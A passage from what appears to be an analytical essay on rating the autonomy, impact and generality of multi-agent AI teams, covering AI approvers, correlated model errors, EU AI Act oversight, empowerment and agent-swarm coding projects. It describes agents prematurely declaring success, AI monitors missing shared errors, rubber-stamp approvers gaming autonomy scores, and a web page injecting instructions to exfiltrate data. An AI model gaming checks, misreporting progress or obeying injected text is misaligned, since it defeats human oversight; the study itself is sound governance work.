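| Can only stop the whole team | A.4 if someone is watching, otherwise close to A.5 | A switch provides little control if nobody knows when to use it |

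Having a person approve the final output lowers the score only if the approval covers everything that affects people. If the person approves job offers but not rejections, the team can turn away most applicants without anyone checking its work. The person also needs enough time for each decision, and someone who has to approve 2,000 letters in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls in-the-loop control the strongest and slowest kind, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. The team would then be nominally at A.3 but operate closer to A.5.

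Sampling the logs catches repeated mistakes better than isolated ones. If the person reads a random 5% of decisions and recognises every mistake in them, they have a 5% chance of catching a single wrongful rejection. If a mistake affects n applicants, the chance that the person sees at least one case is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The mistake must affect 14 applicants before the person is more likely than not to see it, and by then the letters have gone out.

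The stop switch needs to cover all three agents. If the person switches off only the screener, nobody can approve the interviewer's new scores, but the interviewer can still approve letters and the writer can keep sending them.

### An AI system in the approver's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks an agent's autonomy by the role of its user, which may be another AI system. Each overseer in the recruitment team looks like an approver, the user's role at L4. The match isn't exact, because the team's agents need approval for everything, which suggests a lower level. L4 would fit each agent well if it had to ask only about consequential decisions, such as a rejection.

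Another problem is that Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request for an agent's services. The interviewer approves the writer's letters, but if it didn't ask for them, it isn't the writer's user under this definition, and its approvals don't affect the writer's level. Applying the scale to mutual approval requires a wider definition that counts anyone who fills one of the five roles as a user.

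The team as a whole goes slightly beyond L5, the top of the scale, because it has no human user to read the activity log or use the off-switch that even L5 provides.

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would make this difference easy to miss. Each certificate applies to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. To get one, the developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which uses evidence to argue that the agent will behave at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The certifying body, which could be a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, then runs its own tests. Other developers and agents can read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

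In the version of the team that needs approval only for consequential decisions, all three agents could hold accurate L4 certificates. A reader would learn that an approver signs off each agent's consequential decisions, but not that every approver is another agent on the team. The tests might not reveal this either, because the standby user who helps the agent during an evaluation can itself be an AI system.

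The renewal requirement leaves a related gap. A developer has to renew a certificate when the agent's technical specifications or operating environment change, such as when it gets a new database tool or moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Suppose a company replaces a human approver, the only person in the process, with an AI one. It isn't clear that the company would need a new certificate, because the agent has the same model, tools and workspace as before, and its user still has the role of approver.

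A certificate could avoid both problems by naming the kind of approver it assumes. The certifying body could also issue one certificate for the whole team. Feng and colleagues' definition of an agent seems to permit this, since it covers compound software systems with one or more AI models. If the evaluators treated the three agents as one agent, a competent recruitment team would pass the first round of the test, which allows no user involvement, and get L5.

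### Why an autonomy score might ignore AI overseers

The argument for using only human oversight in the score runs as follows:

1. The autonomy score exists to show how much control humans still have over a system.
2. Approval by another AI system doesn't give any human more control.
3. Counting that approval would therefore lower the score without any increase in human control.
4. The score should therefore ignore it.

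The argument depends mostly on the first premise. That premise fits both the concern in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users cede more control, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's use of the score to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. A regulator who saw three scores of A.1 might require only a periodic review of a recruitment system that nobody supervises.

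The second premise has exceptions. An AI monitor that alerts a person to suspicious decisions can give that person more control than reading random logs would. But the person's ability to intervene already counts towards the human-relative score, and the monitor makes that ability more useful. This exception doesn't apply to the recruitment agents, because they don't alert anyone.

Counting AI approval would also make the score easy to manipulate. A developer could lower an agent's score from A.5 to A.1 by adding a second agent that approves whatever it receives. To prevent this, the scorer would have to judge how good each approver is. That is hard to do by inspecting the approver alone, because its value depends on whether it notices the first agent's mistakes, and two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistakes.

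### How often models make the same mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 0.5% of false claims get past both models. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, 5% get past both, ten times as many. With a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, the formula gives about 2.1%.

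Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download, on five datasets, using probes that read the models' internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy also mattered, and a less similar overseer can easily be less accurate.

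Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. An AI approver may therefore become less likely to catch the remaining mistakes as models improve, even though there are fewer of them.

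Kim and colleagues showed how shared errors affect evaluation by using one model's answers to mark another's. The judging model overrated less accurate models, since it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was especially strong for models from the same company. The judging model also underrated more accurate models, because it marked correct answers as wrong when its own were incorrect. In the recruitment team, a weak approver could therefore block good decisions as well as let bad ones through. Errors were also correlated across 20 models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

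Adding more approvers doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how sentences relate in meaning, for example whether one follows from another. Their judgments were scored against the majority view of 100 human annotators. A panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

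On one dataset of 1,000 items, all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The whole panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a legal benchmark. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often produced a different answer.

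Even an estimate that accounts for correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the roughly 2% that a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted, though the exact ratio is uncertain with so few problems. A router or vote that chooses among the models' answers can't be right on any of those 17.

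A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal whether it is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were sometimes confidently wrong in the same way, though it compared them on only 46 difficult science questions.

Most of this evidence comes from models that answered the same questions separately. An approver in a team sees the other agent's proposal first, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be even more correlated when one model judges another's output. But an approver can also have different instructions or access to different records, which the experiments mostly did not test. The results show that a scorer shouldn't assume two agents are independent just because they have different names or come from different companies.

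### Crediting AI checks as a safeguard

Shared errors weaken an AI check but rarely make it worthless, because the check catches nothing only if the second model accepts every false claim the first one accepts. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, the first model alone would accept 100 of every 1,000 false claims. Requiring the second model to agree cuts that to about 21 if their errors have a correlation of 0.25, and to 50 at worst.

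*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) offers some evidence from a setting closer to a team. Eight language models acted as judges in court cases where counsel's material contained a planted error and the correct record was also available. The judges adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). They may have remembered the cases from training, so the low rate doesn't prove that they checked the record.

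The judges were much worse at pointing out the error. They explicitly corrected it in 9% of rulings, or 25% when the prompt stated their duty to do so. This matters a lot when a human oversees a team through its logs, because an approver may avoid a mistake without leaving any sign that another agent made it, and the human then never learns that the other agent is unreliable.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action of very powerful models, and that cheaper AI judges can cover far more cases, including rare failures that occasional human checks would miss. It acknowledges that these judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

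Human oversight is not always effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because people anchored on the number. So a system with a human approver can be less safe than one with a good AI approver, even though the first has lower human-relative autonomy.

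This is a good reason to give developers credit for AI checks, but not by lowering the autonomy score. The score measures whether a person can still direct the system, while the quality of the checks affects how often the system goes wrong. If one number covered both, a regulator couldn't tell a team supervised by a person from an unsupervised team with good internal checks. The recruitment team's entry could instead read "A.5; another AI system approves every decision", followed by the share of planted errors the approvers caught when evaluators tested the whole team.

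If legal duties depended only on human-relative autonomy, a developer would get no legal benefit from having one AI system check another, and might leave the check out to save money. Regulators could require such checks directly, or relax other duties for teams of AI systems that perform well in tests.

Member-relative scores are still useful inside the team. If no person is involved, an orchestrator that gives all the orders and a subagent that needs permission for every step both get A.5 on the human-relative reading. An engineer trying to find out which agent can act unchecked needs scores that distinguish the two.

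### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, European law already requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

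The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The three agents' approvals of one another would not satisfy Article 14, however accurate they were, because none of the agents is a natural person. Giving someone a switch that can only stop the whole team would probably fall short too, since that person couldn't overturn an individual rejection. For certain biometric identification systems, the article also generally requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it.

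Article 14 also requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It doesn't define levels of autonomy, so the choice between the two readings could affect how much oversight a provider must build in. A provider who counted AI approval as a limit on autonomy could describe the recruitment team as three agents with restricted autonomy and propose light supervision. The human-relative reading seems to fit the article's purpose better, since the article is about oversight by people.

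The duty does not apply yet. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market or in service by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

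## Impact and generality of a collective

A team without human supervision can still be harmless if its actions have little effect. Directness of impact, efficacy and generality therefore need separate scores, and on each, the members' scores can be a misleading guide to the team's.

### Acting through another agent

Many members of a team only write messages to other members, who act on things outside the team. For Chan and colleagues, only "mediation or intervention by a human" makes an impact less direct, so a second AI system in between doesn't count as mediation. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mediated environment, influence likewise has to pass through people. They also credit Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some direct influence because it can call other software, and it would be odd not to do the same when that software contains a language model.

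Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's two financial agents, one that recommends trades and one that executes them, could work as a team. Suppose the adviser decides that a client should sell 2,000 shares in a shipping company:

1. The adviser sends the trading agent a one-line message to sell the shares today.
2. The trading agent checks that the client owns them, splits the order into four lots of 500 so as not to push the price down, and picks a time for each.
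3. The broker's software passes each lot to the exchange.
4. The exchange matches each lot with a buyer, and the client now has cash instead of shares.

Some of the buyers may be people, but they don't review the decision to sell, so the adviser's impact is as direct as the trading agent's, even though the adviser only wrote a sentence. If a human broker received that sentence and typed in the orders, the adviser would act only through a person, like the waterworks operator whose commands go to a technician.

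A longer chain can be direct in one part and not in another. If a person has to approve each sale before the trading agent starts, that person reviews the decision to sell but not the choice of lot sizes and times. One directness score for the whole team would hide this difference, so it helps to record which decisions a person sees.

Directness depends only on whether a person stands between the adviser and the sale, and even a chain of ten AI systems gives nobody a chance to stop the sale. The trading agent can refuse or misread the instruction, so the adviser doesn't fully control what happens. That loss of control belongs under efficacy, and empowerment, the measure that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest for the degree of impact, can reflect it.

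### Influence measured in bits

Empowerment measures the options open to an agent. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it gives them the option to open one later.

The calculation uses mutual information, which is how much knowing the action, A, reduces uncertainty about the later observation, S:

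I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the observation before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Empowerment is the maximum of I(S; A) over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has one certain outcome, H(S | A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about.

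Salge and colleagues illustrate empowerment with an agent in a maze that can step in four directions or stay put. In an open area it can reach five squares in one move, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can only stay or go back, so its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. These figures hold even if the agent doesn't move, because empowerment measures what it could do.

The measure also counts only effects that the agent can sense. An adviser that never learned whether the shares had been sold would have zero empowerment over the sale, which makes no sense for a regulator's purposes. For governance, S should probably be what an outside observer can see.

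### Two agents and one door

In a simple version of the earlier two-key case, two agents each have a button, and a door opens only when both press. If the second agent never presses, the door stays closed whatever the first does, so the first agent's influence is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The same is true of the second agent if the first never presses. The formalism also allows the pair to be treated as one agent with two buttons, since Salge and colleagues note that several actuators can always be written as one. The pair can have the door open or closed, so its influence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is higher than either member's.

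That result depends on what each member's partner is assumed to do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) computes a person's influence by averaging over the likely actions of a robot that shares the environment. The same method gives these figures for the door, if neither agent can see what the other is about to do:

| Chance that the partner presses | One member's influence, in bits |
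|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 100% | 1 |

The pair has one bit of influence in every row. A member has as much only when its partner always presses, because the partner has then given up any say over the door and the member alone controls it. Communication also helps. If the partner presses half the time, knowing in advance when it will press raises the member's average influence from 0.32 to 0.5 bits.

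Adding a teammate can also lower a member's empowerment score while raising the team's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to several agents by treating the others' actions as noise in each agent's channel. Suppose two agents push the same cart, each agent's pushes have a variance of 3, and random bumps have a variance of 1. An agent alone with the cart has ½ log₂(1 + 3/1) = 1 bit of empowerment. With a second agent whose pushes count as noise, it has ½ log₂(1 + 3/4), or about 0.4 bits. If the two push in step, doubling the push quadruples the variance, and together they have ½ log₂(1 + 12/1), or about 1.85 bits.

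But the agents have to coordinate, and wanting influence doesn't guarantee that they will. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, each agent tried to maximise its own empowerment. Two pendulums joined by a tendon cooperated when they were about equally strong, but one dominated the other when their strengths differed. A flock of 125 agents split into two groups heading in opposite directions.

Empowerment measures potential, so the door agents have one bit of it even if they never press together. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a version that depends on how an agent behaves, estimated from text records of its actions, and proposes it as a proxy for agentic capability. Two agents that never pressed would score zero on that measure. A regulator might want both figures, since a change of prompt could lead the agents to use an ability they had not used before.

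To convert bits into an efficacy level, the assessor must also decide where the environment ends. The scale runs from 0 to 1. If the door is the whole environment, the pair controls all of it and scores 1. That is comprehensive impact on a physical environment, or E.5, the level Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give to controllers of critical infrastructure. If the door is one of ten such things in a building, the pair controls one bit out of ten, scores 0.1 and gets E.3. Each member, scored with an idle partner, stays at E.0 either way, so the pair ranks above its members in both cases.

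### How many agents, and how fast

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix grades kinds of impact and does not include the number of agents. That number can still affect the grade, because the levels of impact depend partly on how far the effects spread. One agent that controls a two-kilowatt home heater has a local, temporary effect on a physical environment, which is E.3. If 100,000 such agents switch their heaters on at the same time, they add 200 megawatts of demand. If they do that every evening, the grid operator has to plan power stations around them, and the group fits the description of intermediate impact, E.4.

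This works only if the agents act together. If each heater is on half the time, at moments unrelated to the others, total demand stays within about one megawatt of 100, and the grid's operators would not notice the agents, even though there are just as many of them.

Empowerment barely reflects this kind of scale, because it measures the number of options in bits and not the megawatts involved. A single heater offers two levels of demand, or one bit. The 100,000 heaters offer 100,001 levels of total demand, which is only 16.6 bits, and doubling their number would add about one more bit.

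Speed is harder to fit into the matrix. If agents are wrongly changing customers' accounts and the supervisor takes half an hour to notice, one agent that makes ten changes an hour spoils five accounts. A thousand such agents spoil 5,000, or 50,000 if they work ten times as fast. Staff can restore five accounts in an afternoon, but with 50,000, many customers will have acted on a wrong balance before staff can correct it. The number and speed of the agents have therefore also made the damage harder to reverse, yet an assessor could still place all three cases in the same cell of the matrix.

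Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest speed, scale and reversibility as further inputs, but they don't define levels for them or say how to weigh them. They leave that to joint work by industry, safety researchers and governance bodies. Until that work is done, an assessor could list the number of agents next to the E score, as with unconnected copies, and also list how fast they act.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) find it hard to argue that millions or billions of AGI systems (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across the board), each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would fall short of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms large organisations of people. But they also point out that fast digital researchers still have to wait for experiments, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing at will. Extra speed should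 therefore add most to a collective's impact where the work is done entirely on computers.

### General intelligence from narrow parts

Generality seems to be the easiest dimension on which a collective can surpass its members. If a collective consists of a translator, a contract checker, a chemical synthesis planner and a film music composer, none of them above G.2, together they cover domains that require quite different abilities, which is G.3. With enough additional specialists, the collective might reach G.4, which covers most domains of human cognitive work.

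In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. Agents would pass each task to the member with the best skills or tools for it, and would divide or reframe tasks that no single member could handle. The argument is largely economic. The strongest general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and shared protocols let those specialists find and hire one another.

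Tomašev and colleagues see a danger in the fact that such a system could form without anyone planning it, because it might also go unnoticed. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) start from the same scenario and conclude that alignment has to cover the whole system of interacting agents as well as each model.

The network might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired humans only for narrow expert jobs or physical tasks and set all the objectives itself. Such a collective could rate high on generality but low on directness, if it had physical effects only through people.

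Many of today's teams don't fit the hypothesis well. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in current AI collectives is often superficial, because the "specialists" are copies of one general model with different prompts. The gains of such teams often come from working in parallel. A team like this covers only the domains its underlying model covers, so the highest member score is the right score for its generality. That score may be too low for a team whose members have different training, private data or tools.

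### Dividing capabilities on purpose

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, want developers to build collectives of narrow agents as a safety measure. In a bounded multi-agent system, developers limit each agent's capabilities, permissions and resources, and specify what it may receive and return and which tools it may call. The system can be competent in many areas even though no single agent is.

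Advocates of narrow agents argue that people can understand and steer them more easily than a large general model. An inspector can check a narrow agent against a short specification, trace a failure to one component, and read the messages between components. These advocates accept that the system will have less general capability for the same computing power, but consider the tradeoff worthwhile.

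Hyland and colleagues also expect narrow agents to reduce the burden of rules such as the EU's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models. Their case is weaker here, because a system assembled from narrow agents that covers the same domains as a general model raises the same problem as the purchasing system that a developer splits to escape a threshold.

A collective can do things that none of its members can, which Tomašev and colleagues fear and Hyland and colleagues hope to use. A bounded system and a patchwork AGI could have the same agentic profile, but they would differ in whether someone had designed the connections between the agents and could still inspect them.

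### Getting the task to the right specialist

Both views assume that tasks reach the agents that can do them. Suppose a collective has 20 specialists, each of which completes 90% of tasks in its own field and none in any other. The collective completes about 86% of tasks if they reach the right specialist 95% of the time, but only 4.5% if they are assigned at random. The specialists are the same in both cases, so a list of their skills isn't enough to show how general the collective is. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think that a patchwork AGI could appear quite suddenly, when someone adds a better orchestrator to a network that already has the necessary skills.

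Recognising which field a task belongs to usually takes less skill than mastering that field. A hospital receptionist can send a patient to the heart clinic without being able to treat heart disease. But many tasks don't state which field they belong to. "Find out why sales fell in March" might need a statistician, a lawyer or a web developer, and an orchestrator needs a fair amount of knowledge about all three fields to choose correctly. If the orchestrator is a general model, the highest generality score among the members may already be close to the collective's score, in which case the specialists add less generality than they seem to.

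Hyland and colleagues warn that an orchestrator with unrestricted information and authority would bring back the all-powerful single system that their design is meant to avoid. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow routing mandates, using several independent orchestrators that check each other, and leaving safety-critical routing decisions to humans or certified systems. A narrow mandate can limit an orchestrator's influence even if it knows a great deal. An orchestrator that only picks which of 20 specialists receives a task has at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of influence over that task. Most orchestrators also write the specialists' instructions, which gives them far more influence.

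### Combining skills within one task

A collective that sends every task to the right specialist may still be unable to handle a job that needs two specialists at once. Twenty fields make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testing each field separately covers none of these combinations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels count domains, so a collective could earn G.4 without ever combining them. Tomašev and colleagues instead require a patchwork AGI to routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. A collection of isolated experts fails that test however many fields it covers, because some member could have done each task alone. This seems the better test of whether the collective has gained anything beyond good routing.

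Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. An orchestrator sends one agent to search for market news and company filings, a second extracts the revenue and income figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and the orchestrator writes the summary. The members differ mainly in their tools, and a single agent with all the tools could probably write the report too. But the frameworks score agents with the tools they actually have, so the team counts as more capable than its members. The gain is limited to one field, though, and to work that divides neatly into steps.

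Planning a drug trial is hard to divide into separate tasks. The statistician wants more patients, the lawyer rules out some of them, the budget rules out others, and each change forces everyone else to recalculate. Hyland and colleagues concede that open-ended research, strategic planning and work across several domains may be hard to divide, and that a single agent may do better when success depends on one shared context or a long line of reasoning. They would bring in more general agents or humans for such tasks. That is sensible, but it relaxes some of the design's limits on agents for the tasks where generality is hardest to achieve.

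Their security example shows when those boundaries help. They argue that no single office assistant should have private data, access to untrusted web pages and unrestricted ability to send messages, because a malicious page could then instruct it to mail the data out. If three agents split these capabilities but exchange free text, the instruction can still reach the agent with the data, and the data can still reach the agent that sends messages. Restricting the agent with the data to yes-or-no answers means each answer reveals at most one bit. Stealing 125 characters of ordinary text, at eight bits each, could then take 1,000 questions, which someone reading the logs should notice. However, the statistician and the lawyer could hardly plan a trial through yes-or-no answers. They need to exchange more information, which gives whoever monitors them far more to read.

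## Goals and instructions when a task is divided

Dividing a task changes how much each agent has to work out for itself. The orchestrator may start from one vague sentence, while the lowest-level agents follow instructions so exact that an ordinary program could almost carry them out. Underspecification and goal complexity can vary widely within one team, so anyone scoring the team has to decide which level's scores describe the whole.

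### From a vague request to an exact instruction

Hierarchical decomposition means splitting a goal into smaller goals, and splitting those again, until each piece is simple enough to carry out directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a strategic layer for broad goals, a tactical layer for intermediate subgoals and an operational layer for specific sequences of actions. They have the planning of a single agent in mind, but a team can give each layer to a different member. Suppose a clinic wants fewer patients to miss their appointments:

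1. The manager writes to the orchestrator: "Reduce missed appointments without hiring anyone."
2. The orchestrator reads the booking records and finds that patients mostly miss appointments they booked over a month ahead. It decides to work on reminders, rebooking and the waiting list, and writes instructions for a planner in each area.
3. The reminders planner splits its part again. It decides to text patients a week before the appointment and again the day before, and to compare two wordings. It then writes instructions for a writer, a tester and a sender.
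4. The sender receives a template, a list of patients and a time, and sends the messages.
5. Reports travel back up. The sender lists the messages that failed, the planner works out how many patients cancelled in time, and the orchestrator decides whether to spend the money differently next month.

The table gives plausible scores at each level. Underspecification has no numbered levels, so it appears in words.

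| Who receives the instruction | What it says | What it leaves open | Underspecification | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team, through its orchestrator | Reduce missed appointments without hiring anyone | Causes, methods, priorities, and how much of a reduction is enough | High | GC.4 |
| The reminders planner | Set up text reminders for appointments booked over a month ahead, for at most £200 a month | Timing, wording and testing | Medium | GC.3 |
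| The sender | Send template 4 to the patients on this list at 10:00 | What to do if a message fails | Low | GC.1 |

The team gets GC.4 because its subgoals affect one another. Better reminders lead more patients to cancel early, but an early cancellation helps only if someone on the waiting list can take the slot. The reminders planner can pursue its subgoals fairly directly, and the sender has one goal and a short path to it. The team also has to interpret a vague request, which is part of GC.5, but GC.4 seems fairer because the team doesn't invent goals of its own.

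The length of an instruction is a poor guide to the complexity of its goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that one could measure goal complexity by the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. The manager's request is the shortest of the three because it leaves the conditions for success unstated, so a scorer who counted the words in each prompt would get the order backwards.

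### Comparing the team with its orchestrator

The highest member score is probably the right team score for goal complexity, as long as the orchestrator does all the balancing itself, because the orchestrator and the team start from the same request. It is less clear whether the same holds for underspecification. Chan and colleagues require the system to be able to accomplish the goal, and the clinic's orchestrator can't do that alone because it has no way to text anyone.

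Spreading the planning over several members can widen the gap. Suppose the manager's request leaves 30 decisions open. The orchestrator makes 6 of them and passes 8 to each of the three planners, and each planner makes 6 and leaves 2 to its workers. The team has made all 30 decisions, but no member has made more than 6. The team scores far above every member if a score reflects the decisions an agent makes, but the orchestrator scores as high as the team if it reflects the decisions left open in the request an agent receives. Decisions differ in importance, so a real score couldn't be a simple count, but a framework would still have to specify which of the two it measures.

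The sender's exact instructions also provide little assurance of human control. The sender has almost nothing to decide, but no person wrote those instructions. The AI team worked out the timing, the wording and the choice of patients, which the manager had not specified. A scorer who read only the sender's prompt would miss this.

### What people specified in three coding projects

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, had hundreds of agents build a web browser in early 2026. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Cursor then split the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out.

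The later design had more levels. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a root planner was responsible for everything the user had asked for but wrote no code. It could hand parts of the project to subplanners, which could create more subplanners. The workers knew nothing about the larger system. When a worker finished, it sent a report to the planner that had requested the task, covering what it had done, any departures from the instructions, and its concerns. Once started, the system ran for a week without human intervention, though people revised the initial instructions between runs.

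Lin describes a second project in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Cursor gave an improved version of the team the 835-page manual for the database program SQLite and told it to build the whole program in the programming language Rust. Cursor withheld the original code, the finished program, its tests and internet access. After four hours, the team's databases correctly answered between 73% and 85% of the queries in a hidden test suite, depending on which models the team used. All of them later reached 100%.

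*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project with much tighter instructions. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. Sumner, who created it and works at Anthropic, had Claude translate its 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, which took 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate recurring patterns, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. Other agents worked out how each data field should handle memory. After a trial on three files, as many as 64 agents at once translated the rest. Two agents reviewed each piece of work. They saw the changes without the writer's reasoning and were told to look for faults.

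| Project | What people specified | What the agents decided |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | A browser built from scratch; in later runs, also which libraries to avoid | The architecture, the tasks and who did them |
| SQLite | How the database should behave, in 835 pages, and the language to use | The program's structure and the division of the work |
| Bun | The same architecture and behaviour, a close translation, the phases of work and the review procedure | How to express each passage in Rust, and how to fix the errors |

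The SQLite manual is very long, but it describes what the database should do and leaves most of the programming open. Underspecification concerns how to reach the goal, so the SQLite team still scores high on it. The Bun team scores lower, even when scored as a whole, because Sumner also specified how to do the work. Both teams produced complicated programs, so the size or difficulty of the finished product doesn't determine the score.

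Sumner also did much of the work that would have raised the Bun team's goal complexity if the agents had done it. He chose the order of the phases and changed the process when it failed. Anthropic describes a similar structure in another migration, in which Mike Krieger, co-lead of Anthropic Labs, used hundreds of agents to produce 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. That project had eight phase gates and three rounds of adversarial review. Hundreds of agents can therefore work on a project without deciding much about its overall plan.

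The SQLite runs support the idea that planners can take over the hard decisions. A run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, and one with Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Both eventually passed the whole test suite. If the workers had still faced many hard choices, the cheaper model should have done noticeably worse. Lin also found that Fable 5 used far fewer tokens for planning than Opus 4.8, while its workers used several times as many. Fable 5's plans may have left more decisions to the workers, but with so few runs this is only a guess.

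The projects provide weaker evidence that a team can handle goals too complex for any one member. When Lin had Opus 4.5 build the browser alone, it lost track of the work and repeatedly declared success far too early. The models had improved by the time of the SQLite project. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone on that task and, although it graded the results only informally, expected both to have done well. The browser team's advantage may therefore have come partly from the limits of an older model.

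### Decisions that reach the workers unresolved

Even very exact instructions leave a little underspecification, because no planner can foresee every case. The agent that sends the clinic's messages may find a patient on its list with two appointments on the same day, or a teenager whose record contains a parent's number. Its instruction covers neither case, so it has to ask, guess or stop.

Larger gaps often come from the original request. In the browser project, people told the agents to implement the technical specifications for browsers, and agents spent time on rarely used features. People also assumed the browser should run reasonably fast, but the agents didn't balance speed against other goals until they received explicit instructions and time limits. Lin attributes these problems to the instructions. The planners had divided the work without deciding what mattered most.

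When no agent at the top makes a decision, several agents further down may each make it separately. In the SQLite project, Lin calls this "split-brain design", where two planners, unaware of each other, build the same thing in different ways. An old version of the team, running Grok 4.5, produced 54 packages of code, including three separate ones for the database language SQL, while the new version produced nine packages in total. Cursor had told its planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two branches of the work settled the same question. The agents also recorded decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciled any contradictions.

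The Bun project had a smaller version of the problem, because nobody had told the translating agents how to share one copy of the code safely. About two minutes into the full run, one agent set aside unfinished changes, another restored them, and then a command discarded changes. Sumner had Claude forbid these commands in the workflow's instructions, so the agents no longer decided whether to use them.

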